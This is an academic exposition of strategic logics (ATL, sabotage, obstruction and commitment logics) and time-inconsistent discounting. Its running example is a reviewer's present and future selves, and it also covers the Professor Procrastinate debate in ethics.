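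The same kind of edit works in the review example. If idling in the accepted state leads to a good review, ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F good becomes true even in variant 1. But the modeller makes this edit. The formula expresses what *now* could force in the edited game, and *now* may be unable to bring that game about.

### Players who change the game

In a sabotage game, one player, the runner, moves along the edges of a graph towards a goal, and after each step the other player, the demon, deletes one edge. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* shows that if at most one edge leads from any point to any other, the demon can always keep the runner from the goal unless the runner starts there or one step away. The demon can wait until the runner is next to the goal and then delete the edge between them.

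A deadline can make the saboteur's task harder. In one graph from the same paper, deleting the two edges that leave the starting point would cut the runner off from the goal, but the runner moves first and escapes along one of them. The saboteur then needs at least three rounds.

*Reasoning About Dynamic Game Models Using Obstruction Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and Malvone, 2023) assigns a weight to blocking each edge. In every round, the demon blocks some of the exits from the traveller's current position, with a total weight of at most n, but must leave at least one open. The traveller takes an open exit, and the blocked ones then reopen. The formula ⟨†n⟩ψ means that the demon has a strategy within these limits that guarantees ψ on every path the traveller might take.

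The backward computation also works for obstruction logic, with a different test for adding a state to the set. A state is added if at least one of its exits leads into the set and the demon can, within a budget of n, block every exit that leads elsewhere. With a budget of zero, this is the same as the "every move" test. *Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic* extends the approach to models where other agents make ordinary moves alongside the demon.

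Temporary blocks are a poor fit for an earlier self that acts once and is then gone, because the demon has to be present at each of the traveller's decisions. Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026), in *On Angels and Demons*, make the changes permanent. Their Strategic Update Logic also has an angel, who adds edges. The game takes place on a graph in which every state has at least one exit, and each round has two steps:

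1. The angel chooses edges to add, at a total cost of at most n. At the same time, the demon chooses edges to remove, at a total cost of at most m. Every state must still have an exit afterwards.
2. The traveller moves along an edge of the changed graph.

A strategy for the angel or the demon determines its changes from the current graph and the traveller's position. The coalition in a formula can contain the angel, the demon, both or neither. The formula is true if the coalition has strategies that guarantee the goal whatever the traveller and any other player outside the coalition do. The budgets apply to each round separately, so over many rounds the changes can add up to much more than n or m.

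If the demon is an earlier self and the traveller a later one, the difference between temporary and permanent changes shows up in a small extension of the review example. Suppose the traveller starts in a state called *signed*, whose only exit leads to the accepted state, and that every edge costs 1. Write ⟨D:n⟩ for what the demon can guarantee with a budget of n per round when there is no angel. The following formula is true at *signed*:

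⟨D:1⟩X⟨D:0⟩F good

In the first round, the demon removes the edge from the accepted state to the state with no review. The traveller can then only write, so the demon needs no further changes. The corresponding formula with temporary blocks, ⟨†1⟩X⟨†0⟩F good, is false. At *signed*, the demon has no useful edge to block, and by the time the traveller can idle, the demon has no budget left.

When changes are permanent, it also helps to start making them early. To prove that obstruction logic has no equivalent of ⟨D:1⟩F p, Catta and colleagues use a graph in which the traveller walks along a corridor to a junction with many exits, only one of which leads to p. The demon removes one bad exit in each round, including the round in which the traveller leaves the junction. The demon can force the traveller to reach p if and only if there are at least as many rounds as bad exits.

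The angel, by contrast, can give the traveller new options but can't make the traveller use them. In another example from the paper, a user is in the administrative part of a computer system, and the only exit leads straight back to the same place. The demon can't get the user out because it isn't allowed to remove a state's last exit. The angel can add an exit to another part of the system, but the user might never take it. Together they can force the user out if the angel adds the new exit and the demon removes the old one in the next round. An earlier self who wants to force a later one to do something new may likewise have to create the new option before closing off the old one.

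### Choosing with knowledge of the other's move

In ATL, all the players choose their moves at the same time. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, let a formula specify an order instead. They attach to each coalition modality a list P of all the players. In every state, the players choose one after another in the order of the list, and each player knows the moves that the players before it have just chosen. A strategy is therefore a rule that takes the current state and those earlier moves and prescribes a move. With the list in square brackets, the truth condition for the next state is:

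⟨⟨C⟩⟩[P]X φ is true if the players in C have strategies of this kind that guarantee φ is true in the next state, whichever such strategies the other players follow.

In paper, rock, scissors, Alice cannot force a win in the next round under the ordinary reading. With the list [Bob, Alice] she can, because she sees Bob's throw and can pick the throw that beats it. With the list [Alice, Bob], Bob can stop her from winning. In strategy logic, this is the difference between ∀y ∃x and ∃x ∀y, where x is Alice's strategy and y is Bob's. Newman and colleagues prove that their logic is exactly as expressive as a fragment of strategy logic in which each formula quantifies over one strategy per player and then binds each player to their own strategy.

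They also prove a monotonicity result. If, for each coalition member, the opponents who choose before it in one order also do so in a second order, the coalition can force everything under the second order that it could force under the first. This holds because a member who learns more moves can ignore the extra information and play as before. The condition only concerns which opponents choose before each member, so *now* and *later* gain nothing as a coalition from changing which of them chooses first. They may gain if one of them can choose after the editor.

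Applied to a single later self, the result means that *later* never loses by learning *now*'s move before it chooses. It can also gain. Suppose a model's time steps are so coarse that both selves decide in the same step. *Now* chooses which of two papers to read closely, *later* chooses which one to review, and the review is good only if the choices match. Under the ordinary reading, ⟨⟨later⟩⟩X good is false, because *now* might read the other paper. But ⟨⟨later⟩⟩[now, later]X good is true, since *later* can review whichever paper *now* has read. *Later* can also spoil the review by choosing the other paper, so ⟨⟨later⟩⟩[now, later]X ¬good is true as well. When *later* knows *now*'s move, then, *later* alone decides whether the review is good.

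In the original review example, the order makes no difference. No state gives both selves a choice, and it doesn't help *later* to know that *now* is waiting. *Later* can already respond to *now*'s move, because it sees which state that move led to. Newman and colleagues prove more generally that all orders give the same abilities if, for every possible goal, either the coalition can already force it or its opponents can already prevent it.

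Newman and colleagues show that, for the formulas of this logic, knowing the moves a player actually makes is just as good as knowing its whole strategy. So *later* could do no better if it also knew what *now* would have done in situations that never arose.

*Later* can also come first in the list. In the example with two papers, ⟨⟨now⟩⟩[later, now]X good is true, because *now* would know which paper *later* was going to review and could read that one. A real reviewer would need to predict reliably what next week's self will do.

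## What if the present self can predict what the later self will want?

Someone deciding whether to agree to review a paper usually wants to know what next week's self *will* do. ATL leaves this open. ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F good is true if *now* can guarantee a good outcome whatever *later* does, and ⟨⟨now,later⟩⟩F good is true if the two can guarantee one by cooperating. Neither formula's truth value depends on whether *later* loves writing reviews or hates it.

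### Giving the selves preferences

Suppose the reviewer is biased towards the present, so that losses and gains in the current period count in full and all later ones count half. The reviewer answers the editor in the first period, has time to write in the second, and sees the result in the third. The effort of writing counts as a loss of 2. A good review is worth 3 to the reviewer when it appears, a mediocre one is worth 0.4, and no review is worth 0. The deposit is 1, and a reviewer who idles loses it at once. Handing over the deposit costs nothing in itself, because the money would otherwise sit unused until next week.

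| Result | Value to *now* | Value to *later* |
|---|---|---|
| Good review | ½(−2) + ½(3) = 0.5 | −2 + ½(3) = −0.5 |
| Mediocre review | ½(0.4) = 0.2 | ½(0.4) = 0.2 |
| No review | 0 | 0 |
| No review, deposit lost | ½(−1) = −0.5 | −1 |

*Now* values accepting and then writing at 0.5 and declining at 0.2, so it prefers to accept and write. Both the work and the reward lie in the future, so *now* counts each at half its full value. A week later the work counts in full and the reward still counts half, so *later* values writing at −0.5 and prefers to idle. The two selves know the same facts and use the same discounting rule, but they apply the rule from different dates.

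After a deposit, *later* gets −1 from idling and −0.5 from writing, so *later* writes. Any deposit above 0.5 would have the same effect. If the reviewer lost the money one period after idling instead of immediately, *later* would count only half of it and would be indifferent between writing and idling.

### Three ways to plan

Strotz distinguished three ways in which a person with such preferences might plan. A "spendthrift", whom later writers call naive, doesn't notice the conflict, and at each moment starts on whatever plan looks best, assuming that it will last. In variant 1, the naive reviewer accepts, expecting to write the review, but idles next week. The editor gets no review, an outcome that *now* values at 0 and could have avoided by declining. In variant 2, the naive reviewer sees no reason to pay a deposit against idling, because the reviewer doesn't expect to idle.

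A precommitter recognises the conflict and prevents the later self from acting on its own preferences. Strotz opens the paper by quoting a passage in which Odysseus does this by asking his crew to tie him down and ignore his pleas for release. The lock in variant 3 restrains the reviewer's later self in the same way.

A sophisticated planner also recognises the conflict but can't bind the later self. Strotz treats the later self's disobedience as a constraint on the available plans, alongside the budget. The planner then chooses the best plan that the later selves will follow.

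The naive planner's mistake is a false belief about the future. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) models such beliefs without giving the later self any moves. Alice has a library book due tomorrow. Returning it today is worth −1 to her. Waiting is worth 1 if she believes she will return it tomorrow, and −5 if she doesn't believe this. She therefore waits whenever she believes she will return it tomorrow, whether or not she is right. Similarly, someone who predicts every day that they will quit smoking tomorrow may never quit. The paper also suggests a third option for Alice, putting the book on top of her keys, which makes her more likely to return it tomorrow.

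A correct prediction doesn't always leave a person better off. He and Zhou report a result by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which sophisticated people take an immediate reward too early and do worse in the long run than naive people. For example, suppose someone can open a bottle of wine in any one of four years, with pleasures of 4, 7, 12 and 20 in that order, and counts all future pleasure at half its value.

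- The naive drinker waits in the first two years, because half of 20 is more than 4 or 7. In the third year, 12 now beats half of 20, so the drinker opens the bottle and gets 12.
- The sophisticated drinker foresees opening the bottle in the third year. In the second year, 7 now would therefore beat half of 12. Foreseeing that as well, the drinker compares 4 now with half of 7 and opens the bottle in the first year.

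He and Zhou doubt that it makes sense to rank the three kinds of planner, since there is no common standard for comparing them. The deposit raises the same difficulty because it gives *now* a result worth 0.5 instead of 0.2 but leaves *later* with −0.5, and *later* would have preferred *now* to decline.

### Solving the game backwards

Backward induction finds the sophisticated plan by starting with the last decisions, working out what *later* will do at each, and then letting *now* choose among the results. It uses the same tree of moves as the ATL computation, but considers only the move that *later* prefers at each decision instead of every move *later* could make.

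| Decision | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Later*, after a plain acceptance | idle (0 beats −0.5) | idle (0 beats −0.5) |
| *Later*, after a deposit | | write (−0.5 beats −1) |
| *Now*, at the offer | decline (0.2 beats 0) | pay the deposit (0.5 beats 0.2 and 0) |
| Result | mediocre review | good review |

In variant 2, *now* can therefore expect a good review even though ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F good is false there. The expectation depends on the prediction about *later*. If writing turned out to cost 3 instead of 2, *later* would value it at −1.5 and would rather lose the deposit than write.

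The result of backward induction is a subgame perfect equilibrium: at every decision point, including those that the players never reach, no self can do better by changing its own move while the others keep their strategies. Strategy logic can express this condition once the model records what each result is worth. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, do so with ordinary propositions that state a minimum utility. In the review example, let "now ≥ v" be true in the final states that are worth at least v to *now*, and likewise for *later*. Only the finitely many values in the first table matter. The following formula, built from the standard definitions, is true at the offer if some sophisticated solution leads to a good review:

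∃x ∃y [ L(y) ∧ N(x,y) ∧ (now,x)(later,y) F good ]

The abbreviations L and N stand for these conditions:

L(y) = ∀z (now,z)(later,y) X ∀w ⋀ᵥ [ (later,w) F(later ≥ v) → F(later ≥ v) ]

N(x,y) = ∀z ⋀ᵥ [ (now,z)(later,y) F(now ≥ v) → (now,x)(later,y) F(now ≥ v) ]

- ∃x ∃y proposes a strategy x for *now* and a strategy y for *later*.
- L(y) requires y to be *later*'s best strategy wherever *now* might leave it. ∀z runs through everything *now* could do, and X moves to the state that follows. There, ∀w tries every alternative for *later*. The big conjunction ⋀ᵥ requires that, for every value v that an alternative reaches, y reaches at least v too.
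- N(x,y) requires x to be *now*'s best strategy when *later* follows y. Here *now* switches to an alternative z and *later* keeps y.
- The last part requires that x and y together produce a good review.

The formula is false in variant 1 and true in variant 2. Replacing *good* with *mediocre* reverses both truth values.

L(y) has to cover moves that *now* doesn't make. In variant 2, suppose *now* declines and *later* plans to idle after any acceptance, deposit or not. This is a Nash equilibrium, because *now* would get 0 or −0.5 by accepting and *later* never gets to move. But it depends on a plan that *later* would abandon if *now* actually paid the deposit. L(y) rules it out by checking what *later* wants in that state. (The method also assumes that *later* knows which state it is in. A self that has forgotten may have no single state at which to start the calculation.)

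Backward induction always gives an answer when there are finitely many decisions and moves. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) builds on an earlier example to show that it can fail when there are infinitely many choices. In a simple case of this failure, *now* can pay a deposit of any size and wants the smallest one that gets *later* to write, but *later* idles when indifferent. A deposit of 0.5 is too small, but any larger deposit could be reduced slightly and still work, so no deposit is best. In this case the problem goes away if *later* writes when indifferent.

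Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, adapt the idea to programs that learn a strategy from rewards. Standard learning methods rely on Bellman's principle, that the remainder of an optimal plan is still optimal when the time comes to carry it out. This principle fails when the selves disagree, so the paper's algorithm, backward policy iteration, searches for an equilibrium between them instead. Lesmana and Pun see advantages in this even for an agent that could commit itself. A plan fixed at the start may suit the situation badly after random events, whereas a later self who reconsiders an equilibrium plan still has reason to follow it.

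### Which ways of discounting cause conflict?

Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for selves to agree. Let d(k,t) be the weight that the self at time k gives to a reward at time t. The selves never disagree, in any environment, if and only if for every k there is a constant αₖ such that

d(k,t) = αₖ d(1,t) for all t ≥ k.

Each later self must weigh the remaining rewards in the same proportions as the first self did. Only the proportions matter, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant doesn't change which plan is best. If the proportions differ for two dates, the selves will choose differently in some environment that offers one reward on each date. The review example is such a case, because *now* gives the writing period and the period after it weights of ½ and ½, while *later* gives them 1 and ½.

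Strotz's result about constant rates follows when weights depend only on how far away a reward is. Lattimore and Hutter also let the weights depend on the agent's age, which makes other consistent rules possible. For example, an agent is consistent if it cares equally about every reward up to a fixed final date and ignores later ones, but not if it always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, because the last date it cares about keeps moving later.

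An agent that always looks a fixed distance ahead can do very badly. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next one, so it always prefers to wait one more step for the slightly larger reward and never collects anything. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of horizon, although serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

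Small inconsistencies do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance between two selves' discounting by adding up the differences between their weights. They then prove a limit on how much the first self loses, by its own valuation, when every later self simply does what it thinks best:

loss ≤ ε + D(1,t) + D(1,2) + D(2,3) + … + D(t−1,t)

D(j,k) is the distance between the selves at times j and k, and t is a time after which the first self's best plan has at most ε left to gain. For example, rounding errors in a consistent discount rule can't cause a large loss.

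For an agent that knows it is inconsistent, they recommend considering the game between its selves. In a small example, the first self can immediately take a reward it values at 8. If it waits, the second self chooses between two outcomes that the first self values at 9 and 5. The second self prefers the one that the first values at 5, so the first should take the 8. Like the reviewer who declines in variant 1, it gives up its best result because its successor wouldn't cooperate.

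This works even when the agent never stops making decisions, provided that it has finitely many actions and observations and that rewards in the distant future add little. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium then exists by taking a limit of solutions to games with longer and longer finite horizons. There may be several equilibria, however. The agent that waits forever has exactly two, one in which its selves collect at every odd step and one in which they collect at every even step. In both, a self who is due to collect knows that if it waited, the next self would wait too, pushing the reward beyond the current self's horizon. The first self prefers the even schedule, which gives it 2/3 at the next step instead of 1/2 immediately. In general, it is unclear how selves would settle on one equilibrium, which Lattimore and Hutter count as another reason to use consistent discounting.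 The agent also has to know how all its future selves will discount.

### Discounting inside strategy logic

The formula for the sophisticated reviewer depends on values the modeller has already calculated. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) puts some of the calculation into the logic. Its formulas have values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. If p first becomes true after i steps, the discounted formula F_d p has the value d(i), where d is a function that never increases and tends to zero. A disjunction takes the higher of its two values, negation subtracts a value from 1, and ∃x takes the highest value any strategy can achieve.

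Different players can have different discount functions. In one example, Ann and Bob see three job candidates in turn and hire one only if they both vote for that person. Ann is fully satisfied if they hire the second candidate, and otherwise wants to hire someone soon. Bob only wants to hire someone soon, and his satisfaction halves with each step. If Bob votes for everyone and Ann votes against only the first candidate, they hire the second. Ann's goal then has the value 1 and Bob's has the value 0.25, and neither can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.

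The logic can also represent a change of mind, because the count of steps restarts wherever the evaluation of F_d begins. Suppose d(i) = 1/(i + 1) and an agent must choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. If we scale the smaller sum to 100/110 and the larger to 1, as Mittelmann and colleagues do for shares of a pie, the smaller is worth about 0.029 today and the larger 0.031. Thirty days later, they are worth 0.91 and 0.5, so the agent now prefers the smaller sum.

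The reviewer's preferences are harder to express in this logic, which combines values by taking maxima and minima and so can't subtract the effort of writing from the later benefit of a good review. The reviewer's weights of 1, ½, ½ and so on are also a problem because they never tend to zero. The modeller could set the weights to zero after the game ends, but would still have to calculate the totals separately and attach them to the final states.

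### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers disagree about whether a sophisticated reviewer is right to decline. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who can agree or decline to comment on a graduate student's paper. It would be best to agree and then write the comments, and worst to agree and not write them. Declining is in between because the student will ask someone else. The professor could write the comments after agreeing, but wouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 article by Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986.

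Actualists say that what the professor ought to do depends on what *would* happen after each choice, so the professor should decline. Possibilists say that it depends on what the professor *could* do over a whole life. The professor could agree and then write the comments, and so should agree as part of doing both. Possibilists can predict that the comments will never arrive and still hold that the professor has a duty to agree, so they are not making the naive planner's mistake.

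Both sides can also accept the same facts about ability. Goldman considered two definitions. On the first, a person can do something later if each step is possible when its time comes, given the steps before it. This closely resembles ⟨⟨now⟩⟩X⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good, and the professor has this ability. On the second, a person can do something later only if wanting to do it *now* would lead them to do it. The professor lacks this ability. The two sides disagree about which abilities determine the options we should compare when judging what someone morally ought to do.

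The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to the worst result. If the student's whole career depended on getting comments from somebody, it would seem reckless for the professor to agree while knowing that he wouldn't write them. Possibilists answer that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and a conditional duty to decline *given* that he won't write. Critics also point out that a friend ought to advise the professor to decline. Fred Feldman replied that good advice need not be true. For example, if a child always does the opposite of what we say and must turn right to save hundreds of lives, we shouldn't say "turn right".

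A third argument against possibilism concerns self-interest. Christopher Woodard imagined a nervous traveller who could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but who would in fact stay at home after buying the ticket. It seems foolish for the traveller to buy it, and Woodard saw no reason to judge moral cases differently. Michael Zimmerman agreed that the two kinds of case should be treated alike, but he concluded that the traveller ought to buy the ticket, because the later act is under the agent's control in both.

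Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape duties by having a bad character. The professor, for example, escapes a duty to help only by being unreliable. The objection is stronger in the case of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, yet simple actualism implies that he should kill one today. Actualists reply that ignoring what people will really do can also do harm, as it would to the professor's student.

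Jackson and Pargetter tried to keep part of both views by making duties relative to a set of options. The professor ought to decline when the options are agreeing and declining, but ought to agree and write when the options are the complete courses of action. No one can fulfil both duties, but a professor who agreed and wrote would violate neither, because it would then be false that agreeing leads to no comments. This view requires giving up the principle that a person who ought to do A and B ought to do A. Critics add that it leaves open which set of options the professor should act on.

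The debate usually assumes there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* proposes a solution for people who believe free choice requires an open future. In the review example, a reviewer who has only a probability p that *later* will write the review can compare expected values. Accepting without a deposit is worth 0.5p to *now*, so it beats declining when p is greater than 0.4.

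Dividing the professor into two players makes the actualist answer look more natural. Few people would think it right to promise comments merely because a colleague could write them, if that colleague is sure to refuse. Possibilists can object that the later professor isn't a colleague, and that the division removes the reason for holding the present professor to the whole plan.

### "If the later self follows this strategy"

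Stating what would happen requires a way to suppose that a player follows a particular strategy. Van der Hoek and colleagues added this to ATL and called the result CATL, for "counterfactual ATL" or "commitment ATL". The formula C_i(σ, φ) means that if player i committed to strategy σ, φ would be true. It holds when φ is true in the model that remains after deleting all of player i's moves that disagree with σ. The strategies are memoryless, and σ is a name in the language, so a formula can refer to the same strategy repeatedly.

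In one example, three agents share a rocket that can take cargo from London to Paris. Agents 2 and 3 can't guarantee on their own that the cargo reaches Paris, because agent 1 might interfere. They could if agent 1 committed to doing nothing, so C₁(nothing, ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩F Paris) is true.

For the reviewer, let σ be the strategy that backward induction predicts for *later*: idle after a plain acceptance and write after a deposit. Then the formula

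C_later(σ, ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F good)

is false in variant 1 and true in variant 2, where *now* can pay the deposit. It expresses what *now* can achieve if the prediction is right. With a strategy of always writing in place of σ, the formula is true in both variants, since *now* only has to accept.

CATL can also express that paying the deposit is *now*'s best response to σ. This version adapts a formula by van der Hoek and colleagues from games with one round to the review example:

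C_later(σ, ⋀ᵥ [ ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F(now ≥ v) → C_now(deposit, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F(now ≥ v)) ])

If *later* follows σ, paying the deposit gets *now* any value that *now* could guarantee. This is true in variant 2, where the highest such value is 0.5. Assuming that *later* follows σ doesn't explain why it would, so the modeller still has to check *later*'s preferences separately.

The facts that divide actualists and possibilists are both true in variant 1:

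C_later(σ, C_now(accept, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F none))

C_now(accept, ⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good)

The upper formula means that if *later* follows σ and *now* accepts, no review will appear. The lower one means that if *now* accepts, *later* will be able to produce a good review. An actualist who accepts the prediction σ uses the upper formula to advise the reviewer, while a possibilist uses the lower one.

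## Is a later self bound by the strategy an earlier self chose?

In CATL, the supposition that *later* follows σ stays in force for the rest of the formula. In ordinary ATL, a strategy does not persist in this way. In ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p, the outer modality selects a strategy for player a, but the inner modality keeps only the state this strategy leads to, and a may use any strategy from there. Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil (2013), in *Towards an Updatable Strategy Logic*, break an ATL modality into three operations: releasing every player from its current strategy, choosing new strategies for the coalition, and binding the coalition to them.

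Strategies in ATL are therefore revocable. An irrevocable strategy would stay in force inside the inner modality as well.

### An ability that lasts only while unused

In *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (2007), Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga illustrate the consequences of revocable strategies with a single agent, *a*, that sometimes needs a shared resource. The proposition *p* means that *a* controls the resource.

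| State | p | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | false | stay → q1; go → q2 |
| q2 | true | one move → q3 |
| q3 | false | one move → q3 |

The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is true at q1, because a can go to q2, and false in the other two states. Suppose a doesn't need the resource all the time but wants to be able to get it whenever it does. The natural ATL formula for this is

⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p

The formula is true at q1 because a can stay there forever and so always remain able to go to q2 and get the resource. But if a always stays, it never gets the resource, and if it goes, it gets the resource for one step and then never again. So a can keep this ability forever only by never using it.

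ATL gives this result because it evaluates formulas from the inside out. It first finds the states where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is true, here only q1, and then checks whether a can keep the play in those states. The second step does not depend on how a would make p true.

### Replacing the inner agent with a second player

The inner occurrence of a is not bound by the outer one's strategy, so it could just as well be a different player. The conditions for replacing it with one, derived here from the standard definitions, depend on which player is in control at each point.

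A second player b can't have the same abilities as a in the same state. At q1, a can make p true in the next state and can also make it false. If b could do both as well, a could make p true while b made it false, which is impossible. Control therefore has to pass from a to b exactly where the inner modality begins.

After X, the inner modality always begins one step later. So let *now* make the first decision and *later* make all the others, with a marker on the states to distinguish the start from later visits to q1. If ψ is a goal such as X p or F p that doesn't mention a again, then

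⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩ψ is true in the original model if and only if ⟨⟨now⟩⟩X⟨⟨later⟩⟩ψ is true in the divided one.

*Now* has all of a's moves at the start, so it can force the same next states. From those states, *later* has all of a's moves, so it can force the same goals. This would fail if *later* made only some of the remaining decisions. If a third self, *last*, sent the review to the editor in the review example, the inner coalition would have to contain both *later* and *last*.

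After G, the inner claim has to be true in every state of the play, so there is no single moment for the handover. One solution is to add a player, the clock, who decides after each move whether to leave *now* in charge or to hand over to *later* for good. Let *new* be true only in the first state where *later* is in charge. Apart from the starting state, which needs a separate check, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p then becomes

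⟨⟨now⟩⟩G(new → ⟨⟨later⟩⟩X p)

The clock might hand over at any time, so *now* has to keep the play in states where a new successor could get the resource immediately, which it does by staying at q1. The formula doesn't restrict what happens after the successor has used the resource. On this reading, the ATL verdict is reasonable. Whoever takes over from *now* will be able to get the resource, but only one successor will ever get to use that ability.

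### Keeping the agent to its strategy

Ågotnes and colleagues define an alternative semantics with irrevocable strategies. The formulas are the same as in ATL, but when a modality ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ picks strategies for the players in A, they change the model:

1. In every state, each player in A keeps only the move that its strategy prescribes. The other players keep all their moves.
2. Everything inside the modality, including any further modalities, is about this reduced model.

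CATL deletes moves in the same way, but only for strategies that have names in the language. Here the modality ranges over all strategies.

The reduction works directly for memoryless strategies. For strategies with memory, Ågotnes and colleagues first unfold the model into a tree in which every state contains its whole history, and then reduce the tree. At q1, the three semantics give these verdicts:

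| Formula | ATL | Irrevocable, memoryless | Irrevocable, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p | true | false | false |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p | true | false | true |

With irrevocable strategies, the agent can no longer keep an ability by leaving it unused. If a's strategy is to stay forever, the reduced model has no move from q1 to q2, so a can't get the resource. If the strategy is to go eventually, a loses the ability at q2, because the next state is q3. Memory doesn't help, since it only lets a choose when to go.

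The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p distinguishes the two irrevocable versions. With memory, a can stay once and then go, which makes p true after two steps. Without memory, a has to make the same move on every visit to q1, so it either stays forever or goes at once. If it goes at once, it is already at q3 after two steps. In ordinary ATL, memory never makes a difference.

An irrevocable memoryless strategy commits every later self who reaches a given state to the same move. The memoryless and memory-based versions agree in tree-like models, where each state has only one possible history.

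In both versions, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X φ, because committed players have no choices left. For the memoryless version, Ågotnes and colleagues show that removing the outer coalition's members from every inner coalition never changes a formula's truth value. If the outer coalition contains all the players, only one play is possible and the inner modalities have no effect.

This has a consequence for the review example. Suppose first that the reviewer is a single player a, and consider this formula at the offer in variant 1:

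⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F good ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F none)

In ATL it is true, because after accepting, the reviewer can still either write or idle. With irrevocable strategies it is false, because the reviewer's strategy already settles which of the two will happen. Now divide the reviewer into two selves:

⟨⟨now⟩⟩X(⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good ∧ ⟨⟨later⟩⟩F none)

This formula is true in both semantics. After the offer, *now*'s strategy prescribes only waiting, so holding *now* to it doesn't restrict *later*. Dividing the agent therefore frees the later self even when strategies are irrevocable. *Later* is bound only if the outer coalition includes it. If the formula begins with ⟨⟨now,later⟩⟩ instead, it is still true in ATL but false with irrevocable strategies.

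Irrevocability in this sense also differs from a commitment device such as the lock. The lock is one of *now*'s moves, whereas the reduced model is only a way of evaluating a formula and gives nobody a means of enforcing the strategy. Someone who evaluates their own plans this way, with no means of enforcing them, is making the naive planner's mistake.

Ågotnes and colleagues describe revocable strategies as intentions, which an agent may change at the next choice. They interpret an irrevocable strategy either as an all-knowing observer's description of what the agent will do, or as a strategy that the agent has committed itself to and no longer controls.

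### For and against irrevocable strategies

Game theorists usually understand a strategy as a complete plan for every situation that might arise. On that view, it is odd for an agent to switch to another strategy later in the same formula. Irrevocable strategies are also natural in planning, where achieving one subgoal can make another impossible.

Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga (2008), in *Strategic Commitment and Release in Logics for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of an operating system that no group of processes should be able to crash. If os is the operating system and *all* contains every player, including os, the requirement is

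⟨⟨os⟩⟩G ¬⟨⟨all⟩⟩F crash

A designer wants the formula to mean that the operating system has an algorithm under which no crash is possible. But ATL drops the algorithm at the inner modality, so the formula requires that all the players together could never cause a crash, even if the operating system switched to any other algorithm. With irrevocable strategies, the operating system keeps its algorithm and the formula has the intended meaning.

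However, one law of ATL no longer holds for every formula when strategies are irrevocable. The law is that if p might be true in the next state, all the players together can make it true there. It still holds when p is a basic proposition. But it can fail when p is "all the players together can make r true next, and can also make it false", because players who have committed to complete strategies can no longer do both.

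Another loss concerns bisimilar models. Two models are bisimilar if we can match their states so that matched states have the same labels and every coalition can force matching next states from them. ATL formulas always have the same truth values in matched states. Ågotnes and colleagues show that this fails for irrevocable strategies, with or without memory, using two small models with two players:

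- In the larger model, the play first moves to a junction where player 2 chooses between left and right. Each direction leads to a state where player 1 decides whether p will be true next.
- The smaller model is the same except that left and right lead to a single state.

The models are bisimilar, because the states on the left and right have the same label and offer the same possibilities. Now consider this formula at the start:

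⟨⟨1⟩⟩X(⟨⟨2⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X p ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬p)

In the larger model, player 1 can plan to make p true on the right and false on the left. Player 2 can then choose at the junction whether p will be true, so the formula is true. In the smaller model, player 1's strategy has to prescribe the same move whichever direction player 2 chose, because the history of states is the same, so the formula is false.

In 2008, Ågotnes and colleagues used a similar model to criticise their own semantics. The outer modality in the formula concerns only the next state, but the formula is true because of what player 1 will do two moves after that. They argued that an agent has no rational reason to stay committed to a strategy once the goal has been achieved. They also noted that in their semantics a formula's truth depends on which strategies are in force as well as on the model and the state, but they considered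 this unavoidable in any semantics that properly accounts for commitment.

### When should a commitment end?

Ågotnes and colleagues develop alternatives using a story in which two researchers, Alex and Bob, agree to write a paper together and not to start work on any other until they have submitted it. Their commitment ends when they achieve the goal. It should also end if the goal becomes impossible. For example, if Alex leaves research for a lucrative job, Bob would gain nothing by keeping to the commitment. Similarly, a reviewer's promise normally lasts until the review is finished or the editor withdraws the request.

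This is hard to turn into a general rule for evaluating formulas. In ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, everything after the F counts as the goal, so nothing remains to be evaluated after the coalition is released from its strategy. A more useful formula would be ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F(φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ), where φ is the current goal and ψ describes what the coalition might do next. But a rule would have to determine which part of each formula is the current goal, and Ågotnes and colleagues doubted that one rule could cover all cases.

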